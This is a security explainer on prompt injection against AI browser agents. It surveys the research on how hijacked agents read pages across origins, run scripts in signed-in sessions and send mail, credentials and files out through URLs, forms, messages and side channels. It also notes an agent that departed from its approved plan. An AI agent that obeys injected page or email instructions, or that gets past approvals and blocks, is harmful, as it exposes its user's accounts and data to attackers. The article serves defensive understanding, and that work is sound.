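# What an attacker can do after hijacking an AI browser agent, and how to limit it

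## Browser agents, signed-in sessions and injected instructions

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser for a user. People use them to summarise long pages, sort an inbox, fill in forms or compare prices. Many of these tasks need the user's accounts, so the agent often works in a browser where the user is already signed in to mail, files and work systems, which makes it worth attacking. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text or images in content the agent will read, and the agent treats them as instructions. This gives the attacker some control over a browser that is signed in to the user's accounts. The possible harm depends mostly on what that browser could already reach, and the web's ordinary security rules determine much of that.

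### The agent loop

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes a browser agent as a loop. The user states a task once, in ordinary language. Software around the model, usually called the framework, converts the current page into a form the model can process. The model returns one or more actions (navigate, click, type, finish), and the framework performs them in the browser. The framework then sends the resulting page back to the model, and the cycle repeats. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* describes a version in which the model receives the request, a screenshot and a history of recent actions, then proposes the next action.

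The agent reads new page content at every turn of this loop, so each page it visits gives outsiders another chance to feed text to the model. The model only proposes actions, and other software carries them out, so a designer can put a check between the two that does not rely on the model's judgement.

Products run the loop in different places. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, compared seven of them in January and February 2026. Most were browsers with an agent built in, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Google's Chrome with Gemini. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is an extension, which the user adds to a browser they already have. A third arrangement runs the whole browser in the cloud, on the provider's machines. That browser starts without the user's logins, and the agent gains them only if the user signs in there. The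 programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, points to this advantage in ChatGPT's older agent mode, which already let people automate websites without exposing their signed-in sessions. Even within one of these arrangements, products differ widely in what the agent may read and act on.

### Sessions, origins and the same-origin policy

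Suppose a bookkeeper has her mailbox, file store and bank open in three tabs. When she signed in to the bank, its server gave her browser a cookie, a small piece of data containing a long random value. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request to the bank, and the server looks up the value and treats the request as hers. This browser state, chiefly cookies, is her session. The bank checked her password when she signed in and has relied on the cookie since, though some sites ask for the password again before a sensitive change. The cookie doesn't record who clicked, so if an agent clicks "transfer" in that tab, the bank receives a valid session and a properly formed request, just as it would if she had clicked.

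Browsers tell sites apart by origin, which is the scheme, host name and port of a web address. Two addresses have the same origin only if all three match. The bookkeeper's mailbox and file store may belong to one company and share one login, but they are separate origins if their host names differ.

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops a script from one origin reading pages or data of another. If a user who is signed in to her bank and a file-storage site opens a hostile page in another tab, a script there cannot read her balance, her file list or her cookies for either site. The hostile page can try to load the bank in an iframe, which is a page embedded inside another, but it still cannot read the bank's page unless the bank has explicitly agreed to share it. The rule mostly restricts reading, though, and browsers let sites send users and form submissions to one another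 in most cases.

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is an attack in which the attacker's script runs as if it belonged to a trusted site. Typically the site displays text a visitor typed, such as a comment, without first making it harmless, and the browser runs any script in it as part of the page. If that happens on the bank's site, the script has the bank's origin, so the same-origin policy gives no protection.

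In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), one site makes the browser send a request to another with the user's session attached. A hostile page might use this to change settings at the file store without seeing the reply. Servers usually defend against this by accepting a request only if they can tie it to a form they issued.

### Injected instructions and the confused deputy

An attacker can inject a prompt without owning a website. Google, as reported by 9to5Google, says injections can appear in malicious sites, third-party content in iframes and user-generated content such as reviews. Anthropic adds advertisements and embedded documents, and notes that the wide range of actions a browser agent can take gives an attacker more options once an injection succeeds. Injections can also arrive by email. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of a message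 with hidden instructions to forward internal mail to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack succeeds, forwards the mail. The attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

Browser agents are vulnerable to injected instructions because the model receives the user's task and the page's text together, as material to interpret. The browser uses code to keep sites from different origins separate, but nothing equally firm marks which words in the model's input are the user's instructions. Developers train models to prefer the user's instructions, which helps, but a learned preference can fail in a way that a rule in code does not.

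Computer security has an older name for this situation, the confused deputy, which is a program that uses one party's authority on an object chosen by another without checking that the two belong together. In the case behind the term, described by Norm Hardy and retold by Hossen, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file and let its callers choose the name of the output file. If a caller gave the billing file's name, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file. In CSRF, the browser is the deputy, the user's cookies supply the authority, and a page from another site picks the target.

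A hijacked browser agent acts with the permissions of the user's signed-in session, and instructions injected into the page it is reading determine the target. Hossen explains that the standard CSRF defence does not help because the agent opens and submits the service's own form, while the defence is designed to catch forms from elsewhere.

A hijacked agent also undoes the separation between tabs. Suppose a bookkeeper asks her agent to summarise a supplier's page that contains planted instructions. The agent opens her mailbox, reads a message and types its contents into a form on the supplier's page. It has moved data from one site to another without technically breaking the same-origin policy, because no script from one origin has read another origin's data. People can also copy text between tabs, and browsers have always left that to their judgement, but when an agent does the copying,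 the decision depends on the model's judgement.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that when an agent can reach across origins, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. In lab tests with their own accounts and sites, they got ChatGPT Atlas to pass content from one origin to a page on another. The attack required, among other things, that the sensitive site allow other sites to frame it and have fairly loose cookie settings. They also found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for a similar attack if an injection succeeded. OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end injection attack, while Google, Microsoft and Brave acknowledged the reports they received.

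### Following an instruction and running code

Accounts of these attacks often merge two events that have different consequences. In the first, the agent follows an attacker's instruction. It still takes one action at a time from the set its product offers, and every action passes through the model and whatever checks surround it. The attacker can get roughly what a person at the keyboard could. If the model stops following the instruction halfway, the attack stops too.

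The other event is that the agent runs code the attacker supplied, such as a script it inserts into a page or a program it downloads and starts. The model has no further part in what that code does. The code's execution context, the place where it runs, determines which data, sessions and functions it can use. A script that runs inside the bookkeeper's bank page has the bank's origin, so the result is much like XSS. The same script could take little from a disposable cloud machine with no logins. A report of "code execution" is therefore hard to assess without knowing where the code ran.

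What an attacker can do with a hijacked agent depends on the product. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advised particular caution with Claude for Chrome because, as an extension, it could insert JavaScript into web pages. An agent that can only click and type can't do that, but it can still forward the user's email.

### How often injections succeed

Most published success rates measure only the first event, which is whether the model follows the injected instruction. They come largely from system cards, where developers report a model's test results at release.

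Anthropic's reported success rates for prompt injection in browsers have fallen steeply. VentureBeat reported that an attacker that adapted to the model's behaviour succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 across 129 browser environments, with safeguards not yet applied. For its successor, Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder describes that result as applying to Anthropic's own software, so safeguards around the model may account for part of the drop. Zero out of 129 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, by the usual 95% bound. That bound assumes the scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will try, and the true rate could be higher because attackers do not choose at random.

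Anthropic's more recent system cards mostly compare models with their predecessors. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, matched or improved on Fable 5 in every setting it tested, including browsing. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated three weeks later, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that Opus 5.5 resists injections in web pages and tools better but has regressed on text that users paste in themselves, which includes web pages copied into the chat box.

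For the browser test in the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic generated attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then tried them on newer ones, where they still succeed if no additional safeguards are running. Attacks carried over from another model are probably an easier test than attacks tuned to the model being tested, so a low score here is weaker evidence than the same score against an adaptive attacker. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists a separate section on injection in that model's system card.

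OpenAI uses a different measure, a robustness score in which higher is better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. VentureBeat warns against comparing that score with Anthropic's 31.5%, because it covers only known attacks on a single surface. The score is also a poor guide to browsing, since GPT-5.5 was one of two models that approved or registered access their user had not authorised in every undefended run of Hossen's laboratory test. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for attacks made directly through chat and higher rates for those that arrive through tools and outside content, as they do with a browser agent. Google's card for the older Gemini 3 discusses injection under mitigations but, according to VentureBeat, gives no rate.

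An outside benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan covers coding, tool use and desktop control, but not browsing. It uses 1,804 attacks from the firm's public competitions, chosen because they worked across several models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. Desktop control, the closest of these tasks to browsing, had the highest rate, at 4.1% with fifteen attempts. Rates like these can change when the benchmark does. The Decoder reported a fifteen-attempt rate of 2.0% for Opus 5, but the Fable 5.1 card lists 4.8% for the same model, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added.

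Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. VentureBeat reported that single attempts against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time in a desktop-control test without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 98% by the twentieth. The measured figure was 78.6% by the two-hundredth, or 57.1% with safeguards. The attempts were therefore not independent, presumably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

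Anthropic argues that its adaptive coding and desktop tests are harsher than real-world conditions, since a real attacker rarely knows the exact deployment and risks detection with every retry. That argument is fair for an attack on one person, but weaker for an email sent to a thousand inboxes, where each recipient's agent gives the attacker a fresh attempt. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the sender has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

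Designers of these products therefore plan for some injections to get through. OpenAI describes injection as an open challenge for agent security, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it a "frontier, unsolved security problem" when Atlas launched in October 2025. Willison, who quotes him, argues that blocking 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security because a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. Google calls the model that plans Chrome's actions inherently vulnerable to injection because that model has to read untrusted pages. Google therefore has a separate model that doesn't see page content review each proposed action, and it restricts the agent to origins relevant to the task.

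## What an attacker can reach from inside the agent's browser

Once an agent follows an injected instruction, the attacker's reach can extend from the agent's own conversation to the open page, other sites where the user is signed in, the developer tools that a few agents have, files and services on the user's computer, and finally the whole machine. An attacker doesn't have to pass through these levels in order, since an agent that can open local files may have no developer tools.

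### From the conversation to the whole machine

A successful injection is enough for an attacker to reach the conversation, which contains the user's request, the pages the agent has read so far and often pictures of them. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* explains that Claude in Chrome (formerly Claude for Chrome) takes screenshots of the tabs it is working in, and that anything visible there becomes part of the conversation. Other products can add older material. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes an extension that connects the company's coding agent, Codex, to the user's own Chrome. If the user agrees, Codex can consult the browsing history, including history from the user's other signed-in devices. An attacker can also change what the agent tells the user, for example by getting a false phone number into a summary. To obtain private text from the conversation, the attacker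 still needs a way to get it out.

The attacker can see whatever the agent reads on the open page. The agent normally reads the signed-in version, which may show the user's balance or messages, and often reads text further down than the user has scrolled. The attacker can submit forms, change settings or post under the user's name only if the agent can also click or type. If the page embeds a frame from another origin and the agent reads that too, the attacker gets content from both sites.

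An attacker can reach other signed-in sites if the agent can navigate or read several tabs in a browser that holds the user's sessions. The attacker can then read whatever each account displays and do whatever the user could do there with a mouse. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* points out that developers often have cloud infrastructure and monitoring systems open in the same browser, so an agent can move between them by loading another address. Requiring approval for each site limits this access. OpenAI's Codex asks before using each new website by default, although the user can turn this off.

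Programmers use a browser's developer tools to inspect a page's code, its network traffic and its console, where scripts write messages. If a product gives its agent similar tools, an attacker may be able to read data that the page never displays. A tool that runs scripts lets the attacker do nearly anything the page's own code can do.

Browsers run web content in a sandbox that keeps it away from the user's disk. An agent can get around that separation if it can open addresses that point to local files or to programs running on the same computer (localhost). Those programs often require no password because their developers assumed that only the user could reach them. In *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, reports reading local files through Comet and reaching localhost through Comet, Chrome with Gemini and Microsoft Edge. Zenity's accounts of the localhost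 access differ. Bargury (2026), in *PleaseFix*, calls it "untethered" in Gemini and Edge, while the firm's own summary says that both browsers tried to block it and failed.

To control the whole machine, an attacker needs to reach something that runs commands, such as a programming tool on localhost or a desktop program that accepts commands from the browser. Zenity reports gaining this level of control with Comet and with Chrome's Gemini agent. The Codex extension and Claude in Chrome both request Chrome's permission to exchange messages with programs on the computer. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* gives the purpose as integration with Anthropic's own desktop products. The permission alone doesn't give an attacker control of the machine, because much depends on which messages the receiving program accepts. If an attacker's commands run, they can usually read and change everything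 that the user's account on the computer can.

### The University of Washington tests

Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study covers the levels inside the browser. As far as they knew, it was the first systematic test of how these products treat the same-origin policy. In early 2026 they tested seven products: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Comet. They ran Atlas both with and without its agent mode, for a total of eight configurations. They turned on the settings that let Claude act without asking and let Atlas's agent mode use the user's logins.

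They asked three groups of questions. The first concerned whether the agent reads embedded frames and other tabs, from the same origin or a different one, and whether it reads hidden text and text outside the visible area. The second concerned forms and actions, including whether the agent reads a password shown as dots, types on instructions from the user or the page, and inserts scripts. The third concerned what the agent keeps from earlier chats and whether it uses that material in other tabs.

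The researchers built test pages on two domains, each stating that someone named Alice liked a particular animal. They then asked the agent which animals Alice liked. If only the embedded frame mentioned horses and the agent answered "horses", it had read the frame. They recorded a "yes" if a single attempt worked, and repeated each failure at least three times in fresh chats.

| Configuration | Reads a frame from another origin | Reads a tab from another origin | Reads a masked password | Types when the user asks | Inserts scripts | Uses past chats across tabs |
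|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | With permission | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes, if signed in | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No | Yes |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
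| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords | No | Yes |

Every configuration read pages as the signed-in user sees them, so even the most restricted products can bring private text into the conversation. Beyond that, the configurations had little in common. Copilot in Edge read tabs from different origins freely but seemed not to detect frames within a page. When asked near the end of the experiments what Alice liked, Comet listed seven animals it had gathered from earlier chats and pages.

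A "yes" in the table is stronger evidence than a "no", because the table records what each agent did, and an agent may decline something its software would allow. Firefox is a fairly clear case of a software limit. It gives the model a fixed prompt, visible to the user in the chat, that contains the outer page's text but no frames. Atlas without agent mode is less clear. It sometimes included frame content in early trials and then stopped, which suggests that the model was declining to use text it could see. A better-written injection might overcome that kind of limit, but it could not make Firefox's model read a frame it never receives.

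The researchers completed a data theft only on Atlas in agent mode. The user asked for a summary of a page, and the agent included text from an embedded frame belonging to another origin. It then followed instructions on the page and typed the summary into a form, which sent the text to the researchers' server. This version works only if the sensitive site has loose framing and cookie settings, which many sites no longer have. The researchers also made the theft work in reverse, with a hostile embedded frame taking text from the page around it, and that version does not depend on those settings. The University of Washington compares it to an advertisement on an email site taking information from the user's emails.

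The Atlas result shows that the agent could carry data from one origin to another. It is weaker evidence of how hard the agent was to hijack, because the researchers used a simplified injection on their own test pages.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same theft, since all three read frames from other origins and could type into a page. However, the researchers had no working injection to complete the attack. In a basic test, they acted as the user and asked each agent to take whatever actions a page specified. Atlas in agent mode complied, while the other three declined. This suggests that the models can resist a naive attempt, but the study did not aim to find better injections.

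Roesner and Kohlbrenner also tried to forge an action with Claude in Chrome. An embedded frame contained instructions to alter the page around it, and after the user confirmed, the agent ran a script that added a few harmless words to that page. Again there was no working injection, and the test relied on the user's confirmation for part of what an attacker would have to accomplish. But it showed that the agent's scripts can cross the boundary between the frame and the surrounding page, which the frame's own scripts cannot do.

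Anthropic did not respond to the researchers, and Perplexity declined the report, according to the University of Washington. Microsoft, which makes one of the more restricted browsers in the table, funded part of the work through gifts. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now.

### When attacker code runs in the page

Script insertion has its own column because a script, once started, no longer depends on the model. It runs with the page's origin and the user's session there, so it can read everything the page contains, including fields the user has filled in, and request more data from the site's server.

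Many sites mark the session cookie as HttpOnly, which stops scripts from reading it and so prevents an attacker from copying it to another computer. But a malicious script running in the page can still use the session, because the browser adds the cookie to each request and the script can read the server's reply. The usual CSRF defence also fails, because the script can read the token that the server puts in its forms.

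The same-origin policy still prevents a script in the mailbox page from reading the bank's pages. The script normally stops when the user closes the tab or moves to another page, though any changes it made on the server remain. A site can also block the script from making a sensitive change by asking for the password again first.

### The developer tools in Claude in Chrome

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), the extension gained the ability to read console messages, network requests and page structure on 18 December 2025, the day the beta opened to all paying subscribers. Zenity Labs, the research arm of the security firm Zenity, then analysed the product's design by examining the list of tools the model can call. It drew attention to three of them but did not demonstrate a complete attack in that analysis.

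One tool lists the network requests made from a tab. The list leaves out headers and message bodies, so it shouldn't contain session cookies, which travel in headers. But it does include the requests' addresses, and some sites put secrets in those. Zenity mentions session identifiers, private IDs and OAuth tokens (credentials that let one service act for a user at another). Another tool reads the console, where developers sometimes write internal details because they assume only colleagues will look. An attacker who controls the agent can read those details too.

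The remaining tool runs JavaScript in the page that is currently open. Zenity Labs called the result "XSS as-a-service". An ordinary XSS attack exploits a flaw in a particular site and stops working when the site's developers fix it. The extension inserts this script itself, so the script can run even on sites with no such flaw. Zenity adds that Claude in Chrome is always signed in to the same sites as the user, with no setting to turn that off.

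The comparison is accurate about what a script can do once it runs. Roesner and Kohlbrenner independently found that the extension would run scripts on a page and inside frames from other origins, which they checked by changing the background colour. But the comparison understates the difficulty of getting a script to run, because this attack, unlike XSS, has to get past the model's training, any automated checks, the user's approval settings and the list of blocked sites. Zenity later reported getting past these in an attack that began with an email and ended with control of several of the victim's accounts. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* says that Anthropic classified Zenity's reports as "informative" and that the issues remained unpatched when Zenity published in August 2026.

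Anthropic's current documentation contains little about the script tool. It describes Chrome's "scripting" permission as a way for Claude to read text on webpages, a narrower use than both research teams observed. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists no separate switch for page scripts. Even on a site the user has approved permanently, the agent must ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation, but the guide does not include running a script among these actions.

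The guide also prohibits some actions outright, including purchases, permanent deletions and following instructions found in emails or web content. Software can block a recognisable action such as a purchase fairly directly. The ban on following instructions from web content is harder to enforce because it depends on recognising that an instruction came from the page and not from the user, which is what fails in a successful injection.

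Approval plans have a similar weakness. Zenity Labs asked for a page summary in the mode where Claude proposes a plan before starting, and approved the plan. The agent also visited Wikipedia, which the plan had not mentioned. No attacker was involved. Anthropic's guide now says that the agent will not deviate from its plan without asking, and that the newer side panel doesn't use plans and can instead ask before each action.

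### What has changed since the tests

OpenAI has shut down Atlas, the only product on which the researchers completed a theft. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the date it would stop working. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reports that its functions moved into a desktop app with a built-in browser and a separate browser on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says the built-in browser keeps its own browser state and does not use the user's Chrome profile. An attacker there could therefore reach only the accounts the user has signed in to inside the app.

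For tasks that need existing logins, OpenAI directs users to the Codex extension. Chrome may ask users to let the extension read and change all data on all websites and access the page debugger. These permissions give it roughly the same access as Claude in Chrome, though OpenAI says Codex still applies its own confirmations and site lists. The Atlas demonstration doesn't show how either successor handles frames from other origins, because both are different software.

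When Anthropic made Claude in Chrome generally available in August 2026, it added a classifier that compares each proposed action with the user's request and blocks any that don't match. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports a test using attacks written by professional red-teamers, who are hired to find weaknesses. Attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without extra safeguards and never with them. Against Fable 5 with safeguards on, 0.3% succeeded, all in scenarios Anthropic rated low in severity.

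These are the company's own figures, and they apply only while the checks are running. The "Skip all approvals" mode turns off both the questions to the user and the automatic review. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used this setting under an earlier name. The classifier may also help less with scripts than with clicks, because it reviews the agent's actions before they run, and the requests a script makes later are not new actions by the agent.

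Two other changes to Claude in Chrome increase the data available to the agent. In the University of Washington tests, it was the only product that didn't save chats to the user's account. Its newer side panel saves them and makes them available on the user's other devices. At the time of the study, Anthropic also blocked sensitive sites such as banks entirely, but it now says the agent asks for permission before opening a financial site.

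Perplexity has blocked Comet's agent from opening local files, though Zenity says it got past the block twice. Expert Insights' *Perplexity Comet Flaws Let Attackers Hijack AI Browser, Access Password Vaults* reports that administrators can now disable the agent on sensitive domains. Copilot in Edge responded to the Washington researchers that it could not control anything on a page, yet Zenity reports that it damaged a database through a local service. Either Microsoft has since given Copilot the ability to act, or Zenity used a mode that the researchers did not test.

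### One injection in three agents

Suppose the bookkeeper uses an online accounting service where suppliers can attach notes to their invoices. One note contains injected text that tells the agent to collect every supplier's bank details and replace one supplier's account number with the attacker's. She opens the invoice and asks her agent for a summary, and the model follows the injection.

If her agent is a text-only summariser built like Firefox AI Mode, the model can read the text of that page but can't open another record or edit this one, so it can't change the bank details. But the summary might still present the attacker's account number as the supplier's new one, and she might type it in herself.

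An agent that can click uses the service's own menus in her session. Collecting the bank details of all two hundred suppliers takes several hundred actions. Each action goes back through the model and any checks around it, so there are several hundred chances for a classifier to block the attack, for the model to lose track or for her to notice the screen moving. Changing one account number takes only a handful of clicks, so it is more likely to succeed. If the service requires her password for the change, the agent has to stop unless a password manager fills it in.

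If the agent can run scripts, the attacker only has to get the model to comply once. The script can then request all two hundred records as the page's own code would, and the server returns them because the requests use her session. The script can submit the new account number in the same way, though a password check would stop it at the same point. It can't read her mailbox or her bank's site because they have different origins. To reach them, the attacker needs the agent to open those sites and start another script, which gives the model and the checks around it another chance to stop the attack.

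## How data leaves the browser

Suppose a script has collected all two hundred suppliers' bank details from the bookkeeper's accounting service. The attacker doesn't have the details until they move from her browser to a place the attacker can read, a step called exfiltration. A product that blocks it can prevent the theft even after the model has followed the injection.

### Four zones and four crossings

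*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in January 2026, models how data moves through a browser with an agent. It defines four trust zones, and data from different zones should not mix without a check. The first zone is the conversation, including its history and whatever the agent keeps on the user's computer. The second is the servers of outside companies, chiefly the company that runs the model. The third is the websites the user visits, which the same-origin policy should keep apart from one another. The fourth is the wider internet, including the attacker's pages and documents.

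Each tool the agent has moves data between zones, and Trail of Bits sorts these movements into four crossings.

| Crossing | Example |
|---|---|
| Untrusted data enters the conversation | The agent reads a product review that contains an injection |
| Private data enters the conversation | The agent opens the user's mailbox |
| Conversation data changes a site | The agent signs the user in somewhere |
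| Conversation data goes out | The agent opens an address or submits a form |

All four crossings happen in ordinary use. When the bookkeeper asks about her bank balance, the figure enters the conversation and goes to the model company's servers. She no longer controls it, but no attacker has it. If she then asks the agent to send the figure to her accountant, the data leaves as she intended. A product that completely blocked any one of these crossings would lose a feature people use.

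The danger depends on which data flows an attacker can combine. Untrusted text alone can only distort what the agent tells the user. Trail of Bits used it to make an agent recommend a company that doesn't exist, which could cost someone money but leaks no data. If conversation data can also leave the browser, the attacker can obtain the conversation, which may be trivial or may include private details, such as a question about an illness. If the agent can also fetch private data from sites where the user is signed in, the attacker can obtain information the user never mentioned to the agent.

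An agent can also cause a leak by changing which account the user is signed in to. Trail of Bits built a page that led an agent to sign the user in to the attacker's account without notice. If the user mistakes the account for their own, the attacker can read whatever they enter there. Because the user enters the private data, a check on what the agent sends would not find it.

### What Trail of Bits extracted

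Trail of Bits ran these attacks on several real products. It doesn't name them because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researcher and vendor agree on when to publish a flaw. Readers therefore can't tell whether the vendors have fixed the flaws.

In the cross-site leak, the user asked for a summary of material the attacker controlled. The agent opened an unrelated site where the user had a session, read the user's name there and sent it out. It could have taken other text from the page in the same way. Trail of Bits compares the attack to CSRF, but it is worse in one respect because the agent can also read the site's reply and pass it to the attacker.

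The agent also sent the user's likely city to the attacker without opening an account page. It searched for nearby restaurants and inferred the city from the results, which search engines adjust to the person searching.

The same-site leak began with a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of their Instagram page or their latest message, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other messages and sent them out. It didn't have to leave Instagram to find this data, so a rule against opening unrelated sites would not have stopped the agent from collecting it. Trail of Bits warns that any site that shows one person's text to another, including Slack, LinkedIn and Wikipedia, has the same problem.

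### Four kinds of exit

The most direct way for data to leave the browser is in a request to an outside server. Opening a web address sends that address to the site, and many sites log the addresses people request. If the address contains private text, the site's owner can read it in the log. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that such a request can happen in the background, for example when a product loads an image or prepares a link preview.

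A script can send far more data than fits in a web address. Zenity Labs demonstrated this by emailing hidden instructions to a Gmail user who used Claude in Chrome. When the user asked Claude to summarise recent mail, the agent read the email and ran the attacker's code in the Gmail page. The code used the user's Gmail session to read messages in full and send them to Zenity's server. Zenity says this exposed the entire inbox, although the code worked from a list of recent messages. Such emails could make the agent run code both when it acted freely and in the mode that asks before acting.

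Zenity first reported the weakness on 27 December 2025, and Anthropic closed the report a month later. HackerOne, the service that received the reports, closed a second report as a duplicate, and Anthropic called that one ineligible for its disclosure programme. Zenity's account doesn't describe repeating the theft against the action classifier that Anthropic added at general release.

An attacker can get data out of the browser by having the agent submit a form, as the University of Washington researchers did with Atlas. This requires no scripts, so any agent that can type and click can send data this way.

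A hijacked agent can also leak data by sending a message or sharing a file inside a legitimate service, where the attacker needs only an account. Trail of Bits could get Instagram data out through Instagram's own chat when the agent had a tool for using the page. SecurityWeek reports a similar ability in Atlas. In a Zenity demonstration, a comment on X led the agent to open WhatsApp Web, read the user's contact list and send phishing messages to everyone on it. Those messages were meant to spread an attack, but an agent with the same access could also send data to the attacker. If the agent shares a file instead, the attacker can open it within the service.

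The remaining route is a side channel, where data leaks as a side effect of something the product permits. Trail of Bits found one in DNS lookups, which turn a site's name into a network address, and another in an ordinary search engine. The DNS channel worked only if the lookups were unencrypted.

Side channels usually carry little data, but valuable data can be short. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, so it takes only about 20 bits to send. An attacker could get the code out through a channel too narrow for an entire inbox.

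### Why a list of allowed sites leaves gaps

The bookkeeper's employer might let her agent visit only the company's mail service, file store and accounting service. This would stop the agent from contacting the attacker's server directly. But the restriction doesn't distinguish between accounts on an allowed site, so the attacker can open an account with the same mail provider and have the agent send the suppliers' details there.

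Some permitted sites also forward visitors to other addresses, so a check on the starting address can miss the final destination. OpenAI gives this as a reason not to rely on lists of trusted sites. A product could check every address in the chain, but that wouldn't stop data from going to an attacker's account on a permitted site. Side channels are even harder to block, because the request goes to a permitted service and the attacker learns something from the traces it leaves.

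Strict lists also have drawbacks. People visit far more sites than a short list can hold, and OpenAI argues that frequent warnings get them into the habit of clicking through without thinking. A list suits the bookkeeper, who uses the same three services for work every day, better than someone planning a holiday.

### Tests across several products

Most of these demonstrations concern a single product. In June 2026 LayerX, a firm that sells browser security, published a test of six: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Chrome extension. The user asked each agent to work through a page that LayerX had built. The page led the agent to the user's work code repository on GitHub. All six agents copied login credentials from the repository and sent them to the attacker, though the credentials were a harmless text file that LayerX had placed there.

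LayerX reported the problem to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed its product, Anthropic's patch failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied. Mascellino (2026) repeated these claims in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* and contacted the vendors for comment, but the article includes no replies.

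The test is good evidence that the weakness was common. LayerX doesn't report how many attempts it made, so the test is weak evidence of how often an attack would work. The attack also required the user to set the agent to work on the attacker's own page, which is a more demanding condition than receiving an email. LayerX recommends that agents ask for confirmation before reading from a signed-in account. That would probably have interrupted this theft, but the bookkeeper would also have to confirm every time she wanted her mail summarised.

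In an older academic study, *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) measured attack success rates across repeated trials on four agents of that period. They built a city-guide website, posted injections in its comments and gave the agents ordinary tasks such as summarising a page. Of the nine types of attack they described, four need no login or special permission. Those four can stop a task, trap the agent in a loop, send it to another site or falsify its answer. The types that take private data or act in the user's name all depend on access the agent already has.

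What a hijacked agent can leak depends on what it can access. Do Browser, an extension in the user's own browser, revealed a saved Facebook login and sent it to the researchers' server. It also joined a video meeting with the camera and microphone on, transmitting live video and sound from the room. The meeting attack works only if the user has already allowed the meeting site to use the camera and microphone. Browser Use starts a clean browser with none of the user's logins, but it runs on the user's computer and sent out a system file from the disk.

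OpenOperator ran remotely, with no access to the user's logins or files. The researchers made it reload a page until it crashed, which was a nuisance but leaked no data. OpenAI's Operator also ran remotely, but it could keep logins the user had supplied. When the user had told it to handle a task from start to finish, it posted an embarrassing comment under the user's name. The researchers found it much harder to make it post a comment without confirmation when the user had not given that instruction.

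Shapira and colleagues then ran Browser Use with several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, trying each attack 20 times on each model. File theft and social media posts succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, and redirection and denial of service 90% to 100%. With only 20 attempts, a measured 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 92%. The figures also include some of the harder attacks after the researchers reworded them to suit a particular model.

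Those rates are probably a poor guide to current models, since The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero. The preconditions remain more relevant. A newer model may resist more injections, but an agent that can read the disk can still leak files when one succeeds.

### Why the user may notice nothing

In Zenity's test, the user asked for a summary of recent mail and received one. The injection added a task without replacing the user's, so there was no missing result to raise suspicion. The user didn't have to open the malicious email. The copying used background requests, which mail pages make constantly in normal use.

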